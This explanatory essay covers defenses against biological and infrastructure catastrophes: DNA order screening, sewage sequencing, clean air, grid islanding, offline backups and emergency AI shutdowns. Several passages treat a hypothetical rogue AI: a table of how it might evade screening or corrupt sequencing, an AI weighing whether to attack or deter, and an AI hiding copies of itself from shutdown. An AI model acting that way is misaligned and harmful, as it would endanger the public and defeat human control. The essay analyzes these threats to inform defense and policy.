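Biologists routinely buy custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to order a listed sequence, so when an order matches, the company usually asks questions before deciding whether to refuse it.

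DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. Private groups developed software for it in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NIST will test the screening software, suppliers must report suspicious orders, and new benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

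The main gap is still that the policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported a June open letter asking for a legal requirement, as did companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want a law, because careful firms bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

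*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes experts who see other limits in the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks some of its wording leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it covers only new benchtop machines and that synthetic DNA is not the only source of biological danger. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation.

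Nobody has measured how many attacks screening prevents, so its supporters base their case on how many suppliers screen. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and argues that this could be enough if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, and 90% of providers spotting dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those succeeded, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time and risk being reported to the police. A buyer who knew which companies didn't screen would be much more likely to succeed.

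The policy applies only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

### Detecting an outbreak nobody is looking for

Most outbreaks come to light when sick people see doctors and someone orders the right test. Sewage can reveal them earlier, since it also carries traces of the pathogen from people who feel well. In July 2022, New York State health officials announced that polio had paralyzed a man. Laboratories then tested stored sewage samples from the area, which nobody had tested for polio before, and found the virus in some taken as early as April.

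Metagenomic sequencing can find a virus that no one has seen before. Ordinary tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance, but this method reads a large sample of all the genetic material present, and software searches the results for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly. It also works on air collected in an airport or a hospital, although each collector covers only the people who pass through.

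Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier will have infected about 25 times fewer people. The warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and officials may use up some of the time gained by waiting several days for confirmation before they close an airport.

The main technical gap is sensitivity. Viruses that infect people make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, most of which comes from bacteria, so finding a rare virus takes a great deal of sequencing. The earlier a government wants to detect an outbreak, the more it has to spend. By 2024, the American sewage monitoring program covered roughly 40% of the population, but mostly with tests for particular pathogens. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report by Sherwood Randall from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for legal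 minimums for coverage and speed of detection, and for much more pathogen-agnostic sequencing.

### Cleaning the air

Many of the most dangerous respiratory diseases spread through tiny particles that people breathe out, which can linger in a room for hours. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration removes particles from the air already inside. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of whatever pathogens are in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the space above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin's outer layer, so they can shine on the whole room while people are in it. These lamps produce some ozone, an irritating gas, so a room with many of them still needs fresh air.

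All of these methods clean air well. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps cut the amount in the air by about 98%. It is harder to establish whether people then catch fewer diseases, and trials have produced conflicting results.

The most encouraging trials of ultraviolet lamps took place where people shared the same air for long periods. Around 1940, William Wells and colleagues installed the lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, children without immunity were roughly a quarter as likely to catch the disease there as in ordinary classrooms. In a South African tuberculosis ward, Mphaphlele and colleagues (2015) piped the air to guinea pigs and found that lamps and fans prevented about 80% of infections in the animals.

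Trials in everyday settings have mostly found smaller effects. Later trials of ultraviolet lamps in schools could not repeat Wells's result, probably because the children also met on buses and outside school. During the Covid pandemic, Gettings and colleagues found 39% fewer cases in Georgia elementary schools that had improved their ventilation, but those schools may have been more careful in other ways. In 2025, Shoubridge and colleagues reported a randomized trial of ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian homes for older people. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower while the lamps were on, but that difference could be due to chance.

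These results are compatible if clean air protects people only while they are breathing it. Guinea pigs in a tuberculosis trial breathe only the air supplied to them, whereas care home residents are also exposed at close range to the staff who wash, dress and feed them. No trial has cleaned the air in most of the buildings a town uses, so nobody knows how large the combined effect would be.

Neglect is a bigger obstacle to cleaner indoor air than cost. A box fan taped to furnace filters costs roughly $100 and can clean a classroom's air quite well, though it is noisy and its filters need replacing. Larger systems cost more to install but protect everyone who enters, with no effort on their part. Designers of most existing buildings aimed for comfort and did not consider infection. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that sets ventilation standards, published its first standard for controlling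 airborne infection only in 2023.

### Respirators, vaccines and drugs

A reusable respirator is a rubber-like mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. A well-fitted one should cut the particles a person inhales by at least 90%. It typically costs tens of dollars and lasts for years, so a water company could keep one for every employee. Disposable respirators would run out in a severe pandemic. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that such a pandemic would require 3.5 billion.

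Many people don't wear masks even when they are available. Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomized trial of mask promotion in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The masks were mostly surgical, so the trial is weak evidence about respirators, but it shows that a measure looks weak when most people don't use it. Respirators are therefore best suited to people whose work must continue, such as nurses and power plant operators, who can train with them in advance.

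Vaccines have the best evidence of saving lives on a large scale. Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. But the first fully tested vaccine was approved 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and by then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

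Some of the work of developing and producing vaccines and drugs can be done before an outbreak. Sherwood Randall proposes prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, hospitals always ready to run trials, and factories that can switch production in an emergency. Anthropic recommends drugs that work against many viruses, which would reduce the need to identify the pathogen before treating people. Until such drugs exist, vaccines and medicines will usually arrive after the first wave. Clean air and respirators can slow the spread in the meantime.

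### What Buterin's three cuts multiply to

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that combining defenses could stop diseases that no single defense could. He imagines that cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, that infected people find out at once and stay home, which cuts it by a factor of 3, and that boosting the immune system in the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5. These figures are assumptions, and he thinks defenses could do better.

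The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when it is below 1. For measles it is about 15 when nobody is immune. Together, Buterin's three cuts would divide that by 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, to about 0.83, so even measles would die out.

This calculation assumes that every defense reaches everyone. With partial coverage, each defense reduces the reproduction number R from its starting value R0 like this:

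R = R0 × (1 − coverage × effect)

The effect is the share of transmission that the defense prevents where people have it. A fourfold cut prevents 75%, a threefold cut 67%, and a 1.5-fold cut 33%. With several defenses, the brackets multiply. If each one covers half the population, the calculation becomes:

15 × (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.333) × (1 − 0.167) = 5.2

With half coverage, each person with measles still infects about five others, and the outbreak grows rapidly. At 90% coverage, each would still infect 1.4 others, and stopping measles would take about 97%. Half coverage would be enough to stop any disease with a reproduction number below about 2.9. For example, it would cut the reproduction number of the 1918 influenza from around 2 to 0.7. Partial coverage would therefore help a lot against many plausible pandemics, but an attacker who could choose a more contagious disease would defeat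 it.

The formula also assumes that the defenses are independent, which they often aren't. If the same half of the population has all three and the other half has none, R is 7.9 instead of 5.2, because much of the protection goes to people who already have some. Such overlap is realistic, since a rich school district is more likely than a poor one to have clean air and fast tests.

Defenses can overlap in other ways. Someone who learns that they are infected and stays home no longer breathes the filtered air at work, and may infect their family instead. Suppose a person with measles would infect ten people in shared buildings and five at home. Cleaning the air only in shared buildings, with the full fourfold cut, would only halve the total, from 15 infections to 7.5.

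The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people without protection mostly meet each other, as they might in one town or congregation, the disease can keep spreading among them even when the national average is below 1.

Only the fourfold cut can be checked against the air trials. It is close to what Wells found in classrooms, but the Georgia schools' 39% reduction amounts to only about a 1.6-fold cut. If the cut were 1.6-fold and Buterin's other assumptions held, R for measles would be 2.1 at full coverage. The fourfold figure is therefore plausible for a single room but unproven for a society, and his result depends on it. The other two cuts rely on tests and immune treatments that don't yet exist in the form he describes.

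### Which attackers each layer stops

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop weapons. These safeguards also have different weak points depending on the attacker.

| Layer | Small group | State program | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | Works if the group has to buy from a firm that screens | Does little, since a state can make its own DNA | Works on any order the AI places, unless it takes over a supplier or acts through a trusted customer |
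| Sequencing of sewage and air | Works | Works, but less well on an agent chosen to stay hidden | Works if the AI cannot alter the results |
| Clean air | Works for airborne disease | Works for airborne disease | Works for airborne disease, most reliably with equipment that has no network connection |
| Respirators | Work if people know when to wear them | Work if people know when to wear them | Work unless people are persuaded not to wear them |
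| Vaccines and drugs | Work once defenders know the pathogen | Work more slowly against something unfamiliar | Work only if defenders can keep up |

Of the five layers, screening is the most specific to human misuse, particularly by inexperienced attackers like those the novice trial studied. A scientist at a legitimate laboratory might pass its customer checks. Screening also does nothing about natural outbreaks, which the other four layers help with.

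Buterin acknowledges that defenses like his would fail if a powerful AI could disable them everywhere at once, control the authorities running them, or convince people that defense was pointless. A filter with an ordinary fan is hard to disable remotely, but a national sequencing network is easier to corrupt, and whoever runs it gains considerable power over what counts as an emergency.

### Attacks that strain every layer

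Several pathogens released together would overload responses that must be tailored to each one. Laboratories would have to tell them apart, and vaccine makers would have to split their production capacity among several vaccines. The same filters and respirators would work against all the airborne ones.

A slow-acting disease is hard to detect and quarantine because people may infect others for months before anyone falls ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would make it much harder for such a disease to reach the whole world unnoticed. That seems right if the software flags any unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common, but officials would have to act before anyone was sick.

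Diseases that don't travel through the air would bypass two layers of defense. Cleaning a school's air does not stop an infection that spreads through food, water or mosquitoes. Clean water and insect control are old defenses that also work when the attacker is unknown.

Mirror-image bacteria are the hardest case. The molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in Science that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognize such an organism. Natural predators might not control it either, so it could spread widely in the environment. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that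 it would be safe.

Filters trap particles physically, so they would still catch mirror bacteria, and ultraviolet light should still damage the bacteria. Standard sequencing would probably miss them, because it relies on natural enzymes that cannot copy mirror-image DNA. Indoor filters could not protect crops, forests or someone gardening with a cut hand. Buterin says his argument about disease does not cover mirror life, though he doubts that mirror life could kill everyone suddenly. Not creating mirror bacteria is a much better defense than any of the layers.

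### Deterrence by resilience

Defenses that only partly work might still discourage an attack. Sherwood Randall's report calls this deterrence by resilience, which aims to reduce attackers' confidence that biological misuse "will succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage". It argues that deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment are no longer enough on their own, because AI and cheaper biology give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Its program covers prevention, early detection, identifying the source, response and recovery.

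The idea combines older ones more than it replaces them. Making an attack less likely to succeed is denial, and tracing an outbreak to its source matters partly because it makes punishment possible. Resilience adds the prospect that an attack succeeds at first but achieves little, because the country detects it within days and keeps its hospitals open.

This should influence a government that wants a military advantage and has to consider that the disease might reach its own people. It should have much less influence on a terrorist who would count frightening a city or killing a few hundred people as a success. Buterin makes a related argument that a misaligned AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down would have less reason to wait.

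Deterrence also works only if attackers know about the defenses. A country can publicize its stockpiles and the number of schools with clean air, since knowing about a filter doesn't help anyone get past it. Supporters of DNA screening, however, want attackers to know that most suppliers screen, but not which ones.

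## Can power, water and hospitals keep running when their networks cannot be trusted?

To stay open through an epidemic, a hospital needs electricity, clean water and a way to find out which patient needs which drug. Computers now control or record almost all of this. The computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers (the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines) are called operational technology. When operators know or suspect that an intruder has broken into these systems, they need a way to keep working without them.

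The three main fallbacks are to work the equipment by hand, separate part of a power grid and run it alone, and rebuild computers from copies that the intruder couldn't reach. All three help whether the disruption comes from a criminal, an AI agent or an accidental fault.

### Working the equipment by hand

On December 23, 2015, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the networks of three electricity distributors after staff opened infected email attachments. That afternoon they took over the control screens and opened breakers at dozens of substations while the operators watched. They also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so nobody could close the breakers remotely.

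The distributors sent crews out by road to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The computers took far longer to restore, and staff were still operating some breakers manually more than two months later.

To run a site by hand, staff switch each device to local control so that it ignores commands from the network. Someone at the site reads the gauges, reports the readings by phone or radio, and opens or closes valves and breakers when control room operators ask. This takes paper diagrams, vehicles, people who know the plant, and switches and handwheels that work without a computer.

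Staffing often limits how long a utility can run by hand. Suppose a water company has 30 pumping stations and needs one person at each of them around the clock. On 12-hour shifts with no days off, that takes 60 people. On normal 40-hour weeks it takes 126, with no cover for illness. A company might manage the first arrangement for a week but not have enough people for the second.

In March 2019, ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays, hit about 22,000 computers at 170 sites of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer. The company refused to pay and had to work by hand across much of its business, with some retired workers coming back to help run machines. Its smelters kept going with more manual work, but many of the lines that shape aluminum into parts stopped, and several days later that division was still running at about half its normal rate. The attack cost the company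 roughly $70 million.

An attacker who expects manual restoration can prepare for it. In December 2016, hackers cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, later argued that they had also tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect a line when too much current flows, but failed because of a mistake in the malware. Had they succeeded, crews closing breakers by hand would have sent power through unprotected equipment and might have destroyed it.

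Manual work also relies on people trusting what they hear over the phone. In many plants, staff approve an urgent change once they recognize the caller's voice. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted attempts to deceive site staff. Agreed code words would help, as would calling back on a known number if the attacker doesn't control the phone network.

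### How the skills and the switches disappear

Ukraine recovered quickly partly because its distributors had automated their grids fairly recently, so they still had the hand-operated equipment and people who had used it. The journalist Kim Zetter pointed out in 2016 that many American utilities had no manual backup. A company that replaces a staffed substation with a remote-controlled one saves money every year, but it loses the ability to run the substation by hand, which it would need perhaps once in a generation.

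Retirement has a similar effect. CyberScoop reports that many power and water operators are already losing skilled workers to it, and growing reliance on AI in control rooms could leave their successors with even less practice.

The best recent evidence on whether plants can be run by hand is a survey of 696 people who work on industrial systems, conducted by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they could partly manage, and 40% didn't know. Security chiefs were much more confident, and all of those surveyed expected their plants to keep running if their office networks were completely compromised, although SANS warns that it surveyed far fewer chiefs.

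The gap probably has a lot to do with who attends the exercises. The chiefs said these require office IT security staff to attend 83% of the time, but plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to turn the valves, only 58% of the time. Of those surveyed, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or put operations at severe risk.

### Islanding and black start

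Islanding means running part of a power grid on its own, cut off from the rest. Breakers open at the edge of the area, and the generators inside it must then match the area's demand exactly. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the frequency of the current falls. A simple formula gives the speed of the fall at the start:

fall in frequency per second = normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

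H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. If an island with 100 megawatts of generators, an H of 4 seconds and a normal frequency of 50 hertz has a shortfall of 10 megawatts, its frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz, where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds. If nothing intervened, it would reach 47.5 hertz in 4 seconds, and generators would begin to disconnect to protect themselves.

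No operator can react that fast, so islanding depends on automatic relays with correct settings. An intruder who altered those settings could make the island collapse. Solar panels and batteries add no spinning weight, so an island that relies on them has even less time unless their electronics are designed to hold the frequency steady.

If the island goes dark, it needs a black start, which means restarting without power from outside. Most large power stations can't do this, because their pumps and fans need electricity before the station can generate any. Engineers begin with a small plant that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric dam or a diesel generator. They use it to energize a line to a larger station, then connect customers a block at a time, since the refrigerators and heaters in a district all draw power at once when supply returns. When two islands are running steadily,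 engineers match their frequency and voltage and join them.

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after April 28, 2025, when both countries lost nearly all their power at 12:33 p.m. Investigators found no cyberattack. Excessive voltage had made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Spain got power from France within about a quarter of an hour and from Morocco soon afterwards, and restarted several of its own dams. Portugal had no such help at first, and its two black-start plants failed to start the grid until late afternoon. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

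That was a fast recovery, helped by mild weather, neighboring grids with electricity to spare, and instruments that engineers could trust. After a cyberattack, engineers might have to check each substation before connecting it, while the batteries that run its switches drain, typically within a day. Black-start plants, which are meant to restart a dead grid, can also fail. Most of those in Texas had breakdowns or fuel problems at some point during the freeze of February 2021, when the state's grid came within minutes of total collapse. Britain's planning standard is to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

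When the grid fails, a hospital's generators should start within seconds and supply the most important circuits, such as those for operating rooms and ventilators. Spanish hospitals mostly got through the blackout on backup power, and postponed routine surgery. But New York's NYU Langone hospital had to evacuate about 300 patients during Hurricane Sandy, after flooding disabled much of its backup power.

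### Backups that an intruder can't reach

In June 2017, the shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire computer network in a few hours to NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers had spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who each user is and what they may access. Each held a copy of the same information, so the company could easily have survived losing one or two. NotPetya wiped them all at once, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

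The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees flew the drive to Britain. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Staff took bookings by hand in the meantime, and the company's chairman said shipping volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk still estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Copies that update one another protect against a broken machine, but an intruder who can reach one can usually reach the rest. To keep an offline backup, staff copy the data and settings, disconnect the copy, check it for damage and malware, and practice rebuilding from it on spare machines. They also need installation files, license keys and a printed restart order, because most systems can't start until the login system does. For a water plant, the settings matter more than the files, because a new controller is useless until someone loads the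 instructions that tell it when to open a valve.

A clean backup can be hard to find when an intruder has been inside for a long time. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) covers an analysis of past attacks in which intruders spent an average of 185 days in the early stages. After an intrusion that long, a company that kept 90 days of backups would have no copy from before the break-in. It would have to reinstall its software from the makers' originals and restore only its data and settings from backup, after checking them.

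Recovery can also depend on systems that are down. For example, a program may be unable to start until it contacts a licensing server on the internet. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* lists this among the dependencies operators should find before a crisis. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared.

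Hospitals can take months to recover from a cyberattack, even with luck. Criminals encrypted the systems of Ireland's public health service in May 2021 and gave it the decryption key for free within a week. Restoring every server still took until September, and staff worked on paper for much of that time. They could treat most patients but struggled to look up old scans and test results, and sometimes couldn't do so at all. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Hospitals can stay open on paper, but some patients die as a result. Accidents can also force hospitals onto paper, as a faulty update to widely used security software did in July 2024.

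Rehearsing recovery seems to help. Among organizations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restart their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of everyone SANS surveyed. These are the organizations' own guesses, and companies that test every year are probably better run in other ways. Actual recovery is often slower. Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore* reports that almost 20% of incidents in the 2025 SANS survey took more than a month to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

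### Why an air gap is weaker than it sounds

Many operators wrongly believe that an air gap isolates their equipment from outside networks. The report on leaking industrial networks counted about 19.6 million industrial devices and services visible from the internet in 2024, many of them controllers for heating and other building systems. It also found that over 70% of attacks on industrial systems began in ordinary office networks.

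Attackers have been using these connections. Cyberattacks with physical effects remain rare. One security company counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. But recent attacks on energy and water systems have been far-reaching.

| Attack | How far it reached | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| American utility, May 2025 | Intruders stole staff logins through known flaws in phone-management software | No reported outage, but records were too thin to tell whether they got near the controls |
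| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Intruders damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a large heating plant | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating |
| Stadtwerke Landsberg, a German municipal utility, 2026 | Business computers encrypted | No reported effect on supply |
| Water systems in at least 12 American states, 2026 | Intruders reached hundreds of systems | Effects varied |

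The Polish farms kept generating because their turbines and panels didn't need instructions from the grid operator, which is also a kind of fallback and cost nothing extra. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* describes the German case. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices involved at the American water systems should never have been online and had default passwords or none.

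State hackers are also preparing more carefully. In Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), the security company Dragos describes groups that copy alarm settings and plant configurations to learn how a process behaves. An attacker who knows which valve is critical can do more harm with the same access. AI could make this easier to learn, because models can read old manuals and drawings quickly.

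Even machines behind a real air gap need updates, and engineers bring them in on USB drives or on laptops that were connected to the internet the day before. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, reached an isolated plant this way after infecting companies that supplied the plant. In the survey that found the deepfake calls, 24% of respondents named infected drives, laptops and suppliers' media as a way in, up from 15% a year earlier. The share naming suppliers more generally rose from 21% to 30%.

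Plants can scan every drive on a separate machine before use, or install a data diode, which lets readings out but physically blocks anything from coming in. A diode suits a plant that only needs to send reports to headquarters, but it can't be used to deliver patches. An air gap makes intrusion slower and riskier, and it stops an AI agent that can only act over a network. It is less of an obstacle to an agent that can persuade a technician to plug something in.

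### Recent guidance and proposals

In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks infrastructure operators to prepare for isolation and recovery. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control systems. CISA wants them to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months". The agency had China in mind, but an operator that could do this would also be ready for a rogue AI.

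CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and other partners followed with a longer guide in July. Under the guide, operators first list the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and the customers who can't do without it, such as hospitals. They then record every connection to those systems, build in points where they can cut them, and remove hidden dependencies. For instance, a plant's controls may get the time or check logins through an office server, and so stop working when staff disconnect the office network.

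The guide's example is an imaginary electricity company that isolates itself in stages. It first stops people from logging in to the controls from home, and then from elsewhere on its own sites. Next it cuts the links to office systems, then the less important links to other power companies, and finally all remaining links. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a copy of the plan on paper. The guide warns that isolated systems miss their security updates, outside experts can no longer see what is happening, and staff use more USB drives. Operators spread over a wide area may be unable to disconnect completely, and have to encrypt the links they keep.

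The American Hospital Association passed the original advice on to its members (AHA, 2026). The advice is difficult to apply to hospitals because they depend on outside laboratories, pharmacies and record systems all day, while a power station can produce electricity for a while without outside communication.

The aim is to keep running for weeks to months, but only 15% of operators say they are confident of getting past 48 hours by hand. CISA has begun assessing individual operators, but the regional offices that would do much of this work have lost many staff. In a wide crisis, operators would also compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair engineers, so plans that work for one company may fail when many companies use them at once.

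The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that includes sellers of security products for industrial systems, wants Congress and the administration to do more. Its report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on November 17, 2026, followed discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government. It makes 18 recommendations on basic security, the use of AI to defend industrial systems, and resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, these include stricter requirements for secure design, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, and more money for poorer operators.

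In October, the coalition had also asked CISA for binding rules on the industrial systems in federal buildings, including segmented networks and proof that recovery works. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* notes that only seven of 22 agencies had finished the required list of such equipment. The rules wouldn't bind private utilities. Proof of recovery is probably the most useful requirement, because the surveys suggest that many operators have never tested their plans.

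### Would fallbacks make an emergency shutdown affordable?

A government could try to stop a rogue AI by switching off the computers, networks and electricity it needs to operate, but people depend on these too. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that fallbacks for essential services would reduce the harm from a shutdown and so make leaders more willing to order one in time. Fallbacks might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it could no longer count on humans being too afraid to shut it down.

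He grades the responses by severity. The mildest affect at most one data center. The next level shuts down groups of data centers, parts of the network or autonomous robots. The most extreme cuts electricity and industrial production, which he expects would affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He reserves it for when humanity is about to permanently lose power to AI. He thinks the damage from the AI should be at least about as large as the damage from the shutdown.

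Leaders would rarely be sure how bad the emergency was, so the rule needs a probability. If a shutdown would certainly work, it saves lives on average when:

chance that the emergency is real > deaths from the shutdown ÷ deaths from the AI

Gruetzemacher argues that the less harm a shutdown does, the less certain leaders need to be that an emergency is real before ordering one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real emergency would kill 10 million people and a shutdown would kill 2 million. Leaders should then order a shutdown only if they think the emergency is more than 20% likely to be real. If better fallbacks cut the deaths from a shutdown to 200,000, the threshold falls to 2%. But a government that acted every time the chance reached 2% would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and each mistake would kill 200,000 people. Making shutdowns less deadly is a gain only if governments also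 get better at telling whether an emergency is real, a problem Gruetzemacher leaves for later work.

The length of the shutdown matters just as much. Gruetzemacher stresses that switching systems back on before removing the AI would recreate the original problem, and that an AI might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices. Finding them could take weeks. He doesn't estimate how long food, water or hospitals would last in the meantime. The durations in this table are rough planning figures for rich countries.

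| Service | Large data centers off | Public networks off | Power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Mostly unaffected | Runs while staff can visit the pumps and chemicals arrive | About a day of stored water in many towns, then only where generators have fuel |
| Food | Shops that use those data centers lose ordering and payment systems | Several days of stock, with deliveries arranged by hand | Refrigerators stay cold for about four hours and full freezers for about two days |
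| Hospitals | Some lose access to records and use paper | Paper, with slower and riskier care | Generators, often for one to four days without new fuel |

His argument is most convincing for data centers. Switching off those that only train or run AI would do little immediate harm to water supplies. However, many hospitals and shops rent computing from the same few companies that run AI, sometimes in the same buildings. Separating AI from other computing in advance would make a shutdown much less disruptive, and would require changes to contracts and wiring more than new technology.

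In the spring of 2025, the British grocer Co-op shut down some of its own systems to stop an intrusion, and some of its shops had bare shelves for about two weeks. Shoppers could still buy food at other supermarkets. In a national network shutdown, every chain would have the same problem at once, and few shoppers would have enough cash to pay without cards. Gruetzemacher suggests that leaving networks off while restoring the power might be enough to contain an AI. Power companies would then have to run the grid over their own private lines or by hand, and the SANS survey suggests that many couldn't do that for more than a few days.

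The argument looks weak for electricity. A 2011 study for the German parliament concluded that, within days, a long blackout over a large area would make it impossible to supply the population with essentials. American nuclear plants typically store about a week of diesel for the generators that power reactor cooling. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some areas had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than expected in the first six months, or about one resident in 1,100. The same share of the US population would be about 300,000 people. The storm itself caused some of those deaths, but Puerto Rico also received fuel, food and generators from a mainland that still had power. A country that deliberately switched off its own grid would receive much less help, and none if its neighbors had done the same.

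Islanding could reduce this harm if some areas could run safely while the rest stayed dark, but only where engineers were confident that the AI was not already in the local controls. Gruetzemacher proposes that every large power plant have a physical shutdown switch that no software can override, and that two people have to identify themselves in person to restart the plant. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He writes that no government has acted on their work.

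## Can defenses be built before the threat arrives?

Some defenses can be built in time. A software company can often fix a flaw and update its users within weeks, but replacing the controllers in a water plant or the ventilation in a school takes years. Dangerous abilities that only the best closed models have tend to appear roughly half a year later in models that anyone can download. If the danger is a misaligned frontier model, defenders don't get that half year, because the attacker is the first model to have the ability.

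### The adaptation buffer

In April 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for planning around this delay, which she called the adaptation buffer. She reasoned that training the world's best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper soon after someone first reaches it. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help attack a power grid or make a virus. Within a couple of years, a model that once needed a giant data center may run on a gaming computer.

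Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She concludes that trying to stop anyone from ever gaining a dangerous ability would be oppressive and ineffective.

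She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, for example by waiting before they release model weights. Researchers can also forecast the ability earlier, so that defenders can start sooner.

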